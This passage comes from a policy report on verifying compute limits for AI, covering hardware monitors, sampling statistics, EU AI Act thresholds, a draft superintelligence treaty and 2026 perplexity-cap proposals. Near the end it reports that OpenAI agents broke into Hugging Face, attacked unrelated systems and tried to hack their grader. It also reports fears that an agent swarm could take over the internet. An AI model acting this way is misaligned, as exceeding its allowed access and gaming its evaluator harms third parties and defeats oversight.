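The reference recordings are a more serious weakness, because inspectors have to make them on the operator's own chips. Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings used to set the alarm level. The monitor then missed one kind of hidden training completely, without any warning that it was failing. It still detected ordinary training, so testing it with that did not expose the fault. Inspectors would need to know exactly what the chips were running during the recordings, which probably means seeing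 the code temporarily.

### Re-running a sample of declared work

Much of the research on proving what a developer trained goes back to a scheme Yonadav Shavit published in 2023. As Ansari describes it, software on each chip would regularly save a copy of the model and compute a short code from it. Inspectors would later collect these codes from a sample of chips and compare them with the developer's account of the training. Shavit built on a 2021 method by Jia and colleagues, in which inspectors repeat the training between one saved copy and the next to see whether they get the same result.

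To make re-running possible, the operator would keep the saved copies with the data and code. Inspectors would choose a segment at random, and a computing cluster that both sides trust would repeat it. The same program can give slightly different results on different hardware, so inspectors would have to allow a small margin when comparing the new result with the recorded one.

A match does not prove that the account is true. An operator could join pieces of several runs into one false history, and random checks would rarely fall on the joins, the only places where errors would appear. It could also write a program that looked like training but only copied a finished model out of disguised data. In 2023, Dami Choi and colleagues proposed further tests to counter some of these tricks, such as requiring the training data to be in a random order and checking that each saved copy had memorised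 the data it had just seen. Baker and colleagues note that experiments on these defences have been limited. The random-order requirement also cannot be met when a model generates its own training data as it goes.

Shavit's scheme relied on on-chip software, which a state might have altered. Later proposals keep the re-running but draw more of their supporting evidence from network taps and power sensors. The basic problem remains unsolved, and in April 2026 Ansari still listed proofs of training among the mechanisms that lack working prototypes.

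Re-running also can't show that the records are complete. To check that, inspectors have to add up all the verified work and see whether the chips had enough time left for a forbidden run. They can't work this out from power readings alone, because AI chips may perform anywhere from under 1 percent to about 90 percent of the operations they are capable of. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a run that needs 10^25 operations but uses 1.5 × 10^25 because the chips repeat some calculations to save memory. An operator that falsely claimed to have repeated them could secretly use the extra 5 × 10^24 operations for other work.

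### What random checks miss

Suppose inspectors can pick any chip and any moment at random and find out with certainty what the chip was doing. If forbidden work takes a share f of the chips' time, each check misses it with probability 1 − f. The chance that n checks find it at least once is

1 − (1 − f)^n.

If forbidden work takes up 1 percent of a data centre's time, 300 random checks have a 95 percent chance of finding it. If it takes up 0.1 percent, that chance falls to 26 percent, and inspectors need about 3,000 checks to raise it to 95 percent again. In general, the number of checks needed for a 95 percent chance is about 3 divided by the fraction of time spent on forbidden work.

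The table also illustrates the burden of checking. It assumes that each check repeats one minute of a job that used 10,000 chips, that the inspectors' trusted cluster has 1,000 chips of the same kind, and that one in 1,000 checks on permitted work gives a false alarm.

| Share of time taken by forbidden work | Chance that 300 checks find it | Checks needed for 95 percent | Time on the trusted cluster | Expected false alarms |
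|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Over 99.9% | 29 | 5 hours | 0.03 |
| 1% | 95% | 299 | 2 days | 0.3 |
| 0.1% | 26% | 2,995 | 3 weeks | 3 |
| 0.01% | 3% | 29,956 | 7 months | 30 |

In every row, the checks needed for a 95 percent chance of detection draw about three samples of forbidden work on average. These samples outnumber false alarms by ten to one when 1 percent of the work is forbidden, but when only 0.01 percent is, there are ten false alarms for each of them. Inspectors who ran all 29,956 checks would then still struggle to show a violation. Baker and colleagues leave small-scale work out of their framework partly because sampling methods may not be able to tell small violations from statistical noise.

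The number of checks needed to find a breach rises roughly in proportion as the agreed limit falls. At SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, which has 1.1 million H100-equivalents, a 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP would occupy about 3 percent of the site, and about 100 checks would find it with 95 percent probability. A 90-day run of 10^24 FLOP would occupy 0.03 percent of the site, and finding it with the same probability would take about 10,000 checks.

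A hidden project of fixed size also becomes harder to find as the site around it grows. If the project uses 1,000 H100-equivalents, inspectors need about 300 checks at a site with 100,000 but 3,300 at Colossus 2.

Inspectors are more likely to find a project the longer it runs. If a project used 0.1 percent of the chips' time, 300 checks a month would give them a 59 percent chance of finding it within three months and a 97 percent chance within a year. But in Gan's example of a pause, the response window is one year at the start, so a search that long would use all of it. Inspectors could also use power sensors to decide where to look. If the sensors narrowed the search to a tenth of the site without excluding any of the forbidden work, inspectors would need only a tenth as many checks.

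These figures assume that inspectors always recognise forbidden work in a sample that contains it. If they recognised it only half the time, 300 checks would have a 78 percent chance of finding the 1 percent project, instead of 95 percent.

### Staff and inspectors on site

Until the technical methods are ready, inspectors could rely more on direct access. They could count the chips, install cameras and read the code the chips were running. This requires little new technology, but it exposes the secrets that the other methods are meant to protect. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors might live at the site and have limited communication with their home country.

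Employees can also reveal a breach. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 for its Gemini models. Baker and colleagues recommend that the operator regularly send relevant employees to an office that the inspectors control, so that a visit would not mark anyone as an informer. Inspectors could ask each visitor to check the part of the operator's declaration they knew about. An employee unaware of a secret run might still notice that the declared figures were wrong. This protection will weaken as AI systems take over more of the research and fewer people need to know about a project.

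### Splitting a run among cloud companies

Many developers rent their chips, so an agreement might rely on cloud companies to report large training runs. These companies already record how many chips each customer uses and for how long. But a rule that applies only above a certain number of FLOP gives a customer a reason to divide the work.

Ansari describes a game-theoretic study by RAND that used the open language model BLOOM as its example. Training BLOOM took about 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP, and the study showed that a customer could in theory disguise this as 58 separate jobs of 10^22 FLOP each. If the jobs went to different companies and the reporting limit was higher than 10^22 FLOP, no company would have anything to report. The companies would have to share their records to recognise the jobs as a single training run.

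The study recommends combining FLOP limits with checks on who the customers are and what they intend to do. Such checks could link several accounts to one developer, but they would be less useful if a government were helping to hide the connection. Cloud companies can also use software that detects training by analysing power use and network traffic. One such system was 95 percent accurate across ten kinds of model, but nobody was trying to deceive it.

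### What could be ready, and when

The table compares Ansari's later ratings with Scher and Thiergart's estimates of how long each method would take to develop. "Near-term" means that a method needs engineering work but no fundamental research.

| Method | Scher and Thiergart's estimate | Ansari's rating, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips on site | Under 1 year | Deployable now |
| Slow connections between groups of chips | Under 1 year | Near-term with outside equipment, speculative inside chips |
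| Recognising work from its power use | Under 2 years | Near-term, if combined with other signals |
| Re-running declared work | 1 to 5 years | Needs research |
| Hardware-enabled guarantees | 2 to 5 years | Needs research |

Harack and colleagues conclude that states cannot yet verify compliance with rules about data-centre computing, but could after five years of serious effort. They think engineers might design, build and install monitoring devices outside the chip within months, while new features inside chips would take several years to spread. They acknowledge that many questions remain about the cost and difficulty of using their network devices at scale.

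Scher and Thiergart sound more optimistic. They think states could probably verify many agreements even if they had to do so very soon. The two assessments differ partly because Scher and Thiergart would have inspectors make up for missing technology by reading code and visiting sites. Harack and colleagues assume an agreement might have to cover military and intelligence work, where states would refuse that kind of access. They also assume developers can train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, so inspectors would have to cover the small sites too.

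Ansari finds that the mechanisms that would be most useful for a treaty still need research. These are counting operations on the chip, proving what a developer trained and enforcing limits in hardware. Most of the mechanisms that governments could use now either collect general information, such as billing records, or restrict access to chips. Physical inspection is the only one of these that is meant to prove compliance.

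Recent experiments have narrowed this gap only slightly. Kimpson tested the comparison with recordings of permitted work in November 2026, two years after Scher and Thiergart's report, and found no earlier experiment that had tried it with sensors outside the chip.

Features built into chips also take time to spread after engineers develop them. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years for development and another 4 years before enough chips have the features, or up to 8 years in total. They might spread faster if sales keep growing so quickly that recent chips make up most of the stock. But older chips would still lack the features, so inspectors would have to monitor those chips in other ways or have them switched off. Governments may also lose the ability to require such features if chip manufacturing spreads beyond the few companies that now dominate it.

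## Where to set a compute limit: EU law and a proposed treaty

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers if a model takes more than 10^25 FLOP to train. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit concerned with the dangers of superintelligent AI, has drafted a treaty with a stricter limit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would ban training above 10^24 FLOP.

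The two limits differ by a factor of ten, but the consequences of setting them wrongly differ much more. If the EU's limit catches a harmless model, the developer does some unnecessary safety work, whereas under the treaty nobody gets the model. If the EU's limit misses a dangerous model, officials can still add it to their list. The treaty proposal warns that a single miss could be fatal.

### What happens above 10^25 FLOP in the EU

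The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission applies the EU's AI Act, although only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is at least as capable as the most advanced models and therefore poses a systemic risk. A developer may still train such a model, but must evaluate it, reduce the risks found, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

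A developer can try to rebut the presumption but must supply the evidence, and the duties apply while the Commission considers the case. Pointing to safeguards is not enough, because a model that needs them still poses a risk. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) adds that the Act defines systemic risk separately from advanced capabilities, so on its reading a model must meet both criteria to qualify.

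The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold as having systemic risk. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could do this for ESM3, a biology model that took only 10^24 FLOP to train.

### Who counts, and what counts

Developers do the counting themselves. One method is to multiply the number of chips by the length of the run, the chips' top speed and the share of that speed they actually reach. Another works for many language models:

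FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Parameters are a model's adjustable internal numbers, and tokens are the words or pieces of words it learns from. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take about 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU's threshold of 10^25.

| Compute that counts towards 10^25 | Compute that developers may leave out |
|---|---|
| The main training run | Experiments that only taught the staff something |
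| The developer's later training of the same model | Evaluations and safety tests |
| Making private artificial training data, including discarded samples | Making artificial data that is publicly available |
| Training any models merged into this one | Training a stronger model that this one learned from |
| | Calculations repeated to save memory |

The last exclusion makes the count harder for an outside inspector to check, because measuring the chips would give a higher figure than the one the developer correctly reports.

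The Commission also accepts estimates within 30 percent of the true figure. A developer that estimated 8 × 10^24 in good faith might have used 1.04 × 10^25 and would have had no reason to notify anyone.

Developers must estimate their training compute before the main run begins. If the estimate exceeds 10^25 FLOP, they have two weeks to notify the Commission. Otherwise, they must keep tracking the total. Ansari points out that neither the EU nor the United States has set up an independent technical check on whether the reported figures are accurate and include every relevant run.

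### When somebody else modifies the model

A company that modifies another developer's model normally takes on the legal duties only if it uses more than a third as much compute as the original training did. The Commission chose a relative limit because training a larger model on the same amount of new data takes more compute.

This leaves a lot of room for modifying the largest models. The largest known training runs used roughly 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and a third of that is about 1.7 × 10^26. A company could add 10^26 FLOP of training to such a model and stay below the limit for modifications, although that is ten times the amount that triggers the duties for a new model. If the company cannot find out or estimate how much compute was used to train the original model, a fixed limit of about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP applies instead. The Commission expects few modifications to reach either limit at present.

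### Penalties and enforcement

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can demand information, evaluate a model, order changes or have the model withdrawn from the market. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the maximum for companies with a turnover above €500 million. Developers whose models were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

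A fine of that size may be enough to deter breaches of this kind of rule. A developer that hides a large training run from the Commission saves only the cost of complying with the extra duties, since it could have trained the same model legally. Under a ban, it would gain a model that its rivals were not allowed to build, which might be worth more to it than 3 percent of turnover.

Enforcement is at an early stage. The Commission's AI Office, which is responsible for it, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions. The office has also opened a channel for whistleblowers. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person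 team* (2026).

The office still depends heavily on what companies choose to reveal. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report in the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

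### The American line at 10^26

In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California and New York then passed laws that use the same figure to decide which developers must publish safety plans and report serious incidents. A model that took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train is therefore subject to the EU's extra duties but is below the threshold in both states.

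### The draft treaty's limits

The proposed treaty is meant to prevent superintelligence, AI much smarter than people at every mental task, until somebody can build it safely. That could take decades, according to the proposal. The United States and China would lead the agreement and press other countries to join.

The proposed treaty sets several limits on training. The last column of the table shows how long 16 H100 chips would take to reach each one, running at half their top speed with 8-bit numbers.

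| Training | Rule | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed | Up to 1 week |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Approval in advance, then monitoring | 1 week to 2 years |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned | More than 2 years |
| Further training of an older model, above 10^23 FLOP | Banned | More than 10 weeks |

Before a run in the middle range, the developer would hand over its code, its data and an estimate of the compute. An American and a Chinese inspector at the site would both have to approve. The developer could use only methods on an approved list, and the treaty's technical body could pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities. The body could also allow exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

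Owners would have to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. One reason for this threshold is that 16 H100s would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. But the same chips, which would not be monitored, could breach the limit on further training of older models in about ten weeks.

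Other proposals allow much larger groups of chips to go unmonitored. *How to Catch a GPU* lists two that would begin regulating computer clusters at 10^17 and 10^18 operations a second, roughly 6 and 60 times the speed of 16 H100s.

### Limits on research

The treaty would also restrict research that could make its compute limits useless. The restrictions would cover better ways to train general-purpose models, methods for spreading training across many small sites, and improvements in AI chips or their manufacture. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, could continue.

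Officials would check compliance by interviewing researchers, tracking where they work and placing auditors in some organisations. The paper estimates that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to the most advanced work. A government could monitor that many people. But the paper acknowledges that a few researchers exploring an unconventional method on ordinary computers would be much harder to find.

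### Inspections and the veto

Countries would have 120 days to register their chips and move them to declared facilities. They would update the register at least every 90 days, and inspectors could monitor the facilities continuously.

A country that suspected a secret site could request a challenge inspection. The host would have to grant access within 24 hours, and other parties could watch the site and search departing vehicles in the meantime. Each country would face at most 20 of these inspections a year. That is very few, because a forbidden cluster needs only 17 H100s and could be hidden in any ordinary building.

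A more serious problem is that the treaty's Executive Council must approve each challenge inspection by consensus. Its first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. If one did, the other would have to rely on its own intelligence services, which the treaty encourages both to use.

### Responding to a breach

A country accused of a breach would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The Executive Council could then order more monitoring, require the country to give up hardware or call for sanctions. But it would make these decisions by consensus too, so the United States and China could each veto a finding against itself.

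The treaty therefore lets countries act alone. A country with credible evidence that somebody was trying to build superintelligence could sabotage the project, seize its chips or, as a last resort, bomb its data centre. It would have to state publicly what it was attacking and what would make it stop. The other parties would promise not to retaliate against such action if it was measured.

Under the treaty, any unauthorised training above the limits counts as an attempt to build superintelligence. A run of 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP would qualify, even though its drafters do not believe a model of that size would be dangerous. The response must still be proportionate, and a government that discovers such a run on its own territory can report and stop it. But unlike the nuclear test ban, the treaty makes no allowance for small overruns. If estimates can be wrong by 30 percent, as in the EU, a careful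 developer would have to plan for no more than about 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP.

### The case for a wide margin

The proposed ban would begin well below the amount of compute used to train the most advanced models of 2025. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. A training run at the limit would cost around a million dollars.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains the reasoning. Nobody knows how much compute it would take to train a superintelligence, or even a model that could do AI research by itself. Researchers can predict how a model's errors in predicting text will fall as they add compute, but they can't reliably tell from this what the model will be able to do. The predictions also assume that data and algorithms stay the same.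 The institute would prefer to limit capability directly, but fears that measurements would come too late.

Lowering the agreed limit keeps parties that comply further from the danger and gives the others grounds to act sooner, but it does not change what a hidden site can do. To limit a party that cheats, inspectors have to find smaller sites, or the parties have to slow the research that makes small sites more useful.

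### What the margin costs

The most obvious drawback is the loss of better models. People could keep using existing ones, including the 50 to 100 that had taken more than 10^24 FLOP to train by mid-2025. But developers could not replace them with larger ones, however useful or safe those might be. The authors accept this loss, along with the end of the American lead in AI and heavy costs to industry.

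A low limit also brings more parties under supervision. If a run of 10^24 FLOP costs $1 million, one of 10^26 costs about $100 million at the same price per operation, so far fewer companies, universities and criminal groups can afford it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute acknowledges that a run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips is much easier to notice than one of 10^24 FLOP on 1,000, but it gave this little weight in choosing the limit. It also says inspectors probably can't reliably monitor groups of 16 chips. The detection limit of 10,000 H100-equivalents discussed earlier is 625 times as large.

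A wide margin also means each party must give up more, which may make the agreement harder to keep. In the laboratory experiments, uncertainty about the danger did the most harm when safety required a large sacrifice.

### Are 16 chips too few?

When the authors presented the treaty online, a reader objected that the limit of 16 chips was needlessly strict. The largest training runs took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP and had not caused a catastrophe. At 50 percent utilisation, 16 H100s would need

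5 × 10^26 / (0.5 × 16 × 10^15) ≈ 6 × 10^10 seconds,

or about 2,000 years, to do the same amount of work. The reader suggested allowing about 64 chips, which would take 50 years even if algorithms became ten times as efficient.

A co-author replied that the two sides were using different limits. The treaty bans runs above 10^24 FLOP, not 5 × 10^26. Sixteen chips could reach the treaty's limit in two years, and 64 chips could reach it in six months. The co-author added that developers can now train with 8-bit numbers, which halves the 2,000-year figure.

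Neither calculation accounts for changes during such a long run. If algorithms keep improving, a cheat does better by waiting for better methods before starting. The next table shows the shortest time in which a small cluster could match today's largest runs if its owner started at the best moment. It assumes 8-bit numbers, 50 percent utilisation and no chip improvement. It also ignores memory limits, which would make such a large run difficult on so few chips.

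| How fast the compute needed falls | 16 H100s | 64 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 990 years | 248 years |
| By a factor of 1.5 a year | 17 years | 14 years |
| By a factor of 3 a year | 7.3 years | 6.0 years |

If algorithms improve rapidly, allowing 64 chips instead of 16 would save a cheat only about 15 months, so the reader is right that the exact number of chips matters less than it seems. But a tenfold allowance for better algorithms, which the reader considered conservative, would be used up in only about two years at the fastest rate in the table. How long either limit holds depends mainly on whether the parties can stop research on algorithms.

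### Why a fixed limit gets weaker

The treaty proposal uses a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a limit has to fall by a factor of 27 (3 × 3 × 3) in three years to stay equally strict. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute thinks more recent data point to a much faster decline but gives no figure, so the second and third rows below are only illustrations.

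| Yearly fall in compute needed | Total fall in three years | What a limit of 10^25 FLOP must become | What a limit of 10^24 FLOP must become | What a limit of 16 H100s must become |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of 3 | 27 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 0.6 of a chip |
| Factor of 5 | 125 | 8 × 10^22 | 8 × 10^21 | 0.13 of a chip |
| Factor of 10 | 1,000 | 10^22 | 10^21 | 0.016 of a chip |

Even at the slowest of these rates, the parties would have to monitor single chips after three years, and eventually home computers. The authors doubt that anyone could do this and think it would be wrong to try, so they want to restrict research as well as compute.

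The limit starts to weaken before a treaty is signed. The draft treaty dates from November 2025. If the compute needed to reach a given capability has fallen by a factor of three since then, a training run at the 10^24 limit can now produce a model as capable as one that took 3 × 10^24 at the time. DeepSeek-V3, which was close to the state of the art in 2025, took about that much compute to train.

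Progress can also be sudden. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to almost two years of ordinary progress. A limit that fell on a fixed schedule would be too high right after such a discovery.

Cheaper computing does not by itself require a lower limit in FLOP. Suppose the price of each operation halves in three years while the number of operations needed to train a model with a given capability falls by a factor of 27. The cost of training that model falls by a factor of 54, but the limit has to fall only by a factor of 27. Cheaper operations let more parties reach the limit without making a training run at the limit any more capable. The price users pay for a model's answers is an even poorer guide to how far the limit should fall, since it also depends on competition and on how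 efficiently companies run their models.

### Who can move the line

The EU may need to raise its compute threshold over time, whereas a limit meant to keep everyone below a fixed level of danger has to come down as algorithms improve. EU law applies to models that match the most advanced ones, and the European Commission expects that standard to rise as AI improves. A threshold meant to identify those models therefore has to go up as training runs grow. The largest runs already use about 50 times the EU's 10^25 FLOP, so the threshold now covers many models that are far from the largest.

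The Commission can change the figure through a delegated act, which *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes as a way to update it without full parliamentary approval. Under the draft treaty, the head of the technical body could change a limit immediately in an emergency, but only for 30 days. After that the Executive Council would have to agree, so the United States or China could keep an outdated limit in place. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, it falls by almost 9 percent in 30 days.

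### What a FLOP count misses

A count of training operations can miss much of what makes a model capable. In distillation, developers train a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one, so it gains some of the stronger model's abilities with much less compute. EU developers do not have to count the compute used to train the stronger model. The draft treaty would leave in use models trained with hundreds of times its compute limit, and developers could distill from these. Inspectors might notice distillation in a run above 10^22 FLOP, since they would see the training data, but they would not see the data for a smaller run.

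Training after the first stage is also a problem, because researchers know less about how that compute affects capability. The EU counts this compute when the original developer does the training, but applies its generous one-third rule to other companies. The treaty's fixed limit of 10^23 FLOP is much tighter. For a model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, it allows additional training with only one five-thousandth of the original compute.

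Developers can also improve a model's answers by letting it compute for longer before it replies. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the existing compute rules it reviewed places any duty on compute used this way. A model could therefore become more capable without any change in its training compute. The paper also criticises exceptions in the AI Act for models that companies use internally. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research and development before they reach the market.

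The treaty proposal recognises that limiting training is not enough if a dangerous model already exists, because its owner only has to run it. In August 2025, it judged that existing models were not clearly able to do research that would speed up the creation of superintelligence much. Models have improved a great deal since then. If permitted models can now do the forbidden research, inspectors would have to check what those models are working on, which the proposal predicts would be much harder than spotting a new training run.

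### A first filter

*The Limits of Thresholds*, by the AI company Cohere, objects more broadly that compute is not the same as capability, and that capability is not the same as risk, which also depends on how people use a model. Cohere would itself be subject to such rules, but the treaty proposal also accepts that compute is only loosely linked to danger.

Supporters of compute thresholds mostly defend them as a way to decide which models need closer scrutiny. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* calls compute an indirect but practical measure of risk, because officials can measure it and act before a model exists. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that crossing a threshold could trigger an audit before training starts. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), 166 experts generally agreed that regulators should use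 several types of threshold for different purposes.

This defence works well for the EU's rule, because developers can contest the presumption, officials can add models that the line misses, and better tests can correct an imperfect count. It also works well for the treaty's 10^22 line, above which inspectors examine each run before deciding whether to allow it. It is much weaker for the ban at 10^24, because crossing that line is itself the offence and no later test checks whether the model is dangerous. The ban has to depend on the margin instead, and the margin lasts only while the parties can hold back research or keep lowering the limit.

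## The 2026 proposals to cap model capability

A limit on training FLOP can miss some of the most capable models. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP each to train, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report in the Chinese technology press. Some of these models had advanced the frontier. By then, leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic had proposed two other kinds of limit. One would cap how well a model can predict text, and the other would make a company wait before using a new model to help build the next.

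### How rivals came to ask for common limits

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Fortune, 2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development, in which AI systems do the research, but did not ask for the slowdown itself. The trade publication SmarterX later counted more than 1,300 signers, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg.

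In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and called for companies to slow down. He wrote that progress had sped up sharply since the summer, mainly because AI was increasingly able to help build its successors. He was also alarmed by the break-in at Hugging Face, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet.

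Amodei saw little point in a pause in 2023, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Current models are worth studying, and he thinks an extra year or two of such work could greatly reduce the risk. His plan starts with outside evaluators inside each company, which Anthropic promised to accept regardless of what its rivals did. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and their governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He warns that some agreements between companies would be legally difficult without government support. Competition law generally forbids rivals from restricting output together, which is what the railway cartel described earlier did.

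The US government took up part of these proposals. On 29 September, companies signed with President Trump the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the first auditors may start work before they have a standard to apply.

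### Perplexity and its logarithm

None of this settled how to measure the pace of progress. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 22 November 2026) proposed that companies use perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text it has not seen.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model reads a vast amount of text and learns to predict each next token. It does this by giving a probability to every token that might follow. Suppose that the four tokens that actually come next are ones to which the model gave probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of these numbers:

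(0.69 + 1.39 + 0.22 + 2.30) / 4 = 1.15.

Perplexity is e^1.15, or about 3.2, so the model's average uncertainty was equivalent to choosing among 3.2 equally likely tokens. Lower scores are better. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

Good prediction also makes text easier to compress, because a computer can store a likely token in fewer bits. A loss of 1.15 corresponds to about 1.7 bits per token. For this reason, Pachocki describes training as building a compressor.

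OpenAI has tracked its models' perplexity since at least 2019 and, since GPT-3.5, has measured it on internal code that it keeps out of training, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). The losses below are OpenAI's, as listed in KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) and overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The next two columns assume that the losses use natural logarithms, as is usual.

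| Loss | Perplexity | Bits per token | What OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.69 | 1.43 | GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT |
| 0.91 | 2.48 | 1.31 | GPT-4 |
| 0.76 | 2.14 | 1.10 | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.70 to 0.68 | 2.01 to 1.97 | 1.01 to 0.98 | Further transformative capabilities, not yet known |

### The limit that Pachocki proposes

Pachocki treats perplexity as a measure of general ability because he thinks most of a model's intelligence comes from pretraining and other techniques mainly harness it. If surprising new abilities tend to appear as prediction improves, falling perplexity can be an early sign of them, before anybody knows what to test for. The measure also works the same way whether people or AI systems did the research.

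Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, agrees that loss has remained a useful measure of progress while many benchmarks became obsolete. Unlike a FLOP count, loss also reflects improvements in training efficiency, which let a developer's models reach a lower loss with the same compute.

The window from 0.68 to 0.70 is an extrapolation from recent progress. Pachocki expects transformative capabilities there but does not know what they will be, and warns that developers may not be testing for them yet. The window is therefore not an estimate of the danger threshold. It is also less precise than it looks. It extends only about 1.4 percent either side of its midpoint, but its width of 0.02 is almost a tenth of the 0.23 by which loss fell between GPT-3.5 and models capable of groundbreaking mathematics. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which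 capabilities would appear at which loss.

Pachocki wants developers to agree on a first limit on model capability, using perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross it until they reach a milestone, defined in advance, in understanding and monitoring AI. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of having a second system read the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. He expects the main existing methods of checking model safety to become less reliable. Once developers reached the milestone, they would set the next limit. He has not proposed a number for the first limit.

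On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, also called for limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Companies would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each successive limit, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. They disclosed that OpenAI had paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September, "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI". The Rupture Brief notes that their essay names no outside verifier or government overseer.

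### Kaplan's reply

On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered Pachocki in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own loss curve. He calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he thinks it has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

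Loss does not register what a model gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which it attempts tasks and training rewards good results. Kaplan illustrates this with Anthropic's internal capability index, on which a higher score means a more capable model. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of his post, lists these figures for OpenAI's models:

| Model | Loss | Capability score |
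|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

An agreement never to go below a loss of 0.90 would have allowed developers to build o3 but not GPT-4.5, which is less capable. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, finds the same pattern over a longer period. OpenAI's curve shows little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. A cap just below GPT-4's loss might therefore have allowed nearly three years of progress. Such a cap would have more effect now, because pretraining has improved quickly since GPT-5.3.

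Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress a cap would prevent, using open-weight models, whose developers publish their parameters. Among reasoning models with the same pretraining perplexity, capability rose about 52 percent as fast as at the open-weight frontier, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 35 to 75 percent. If that held for the leading companies, a cap could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts that the result transfers so neatly, because companies under a cap would put more effort into the methods still available to them.

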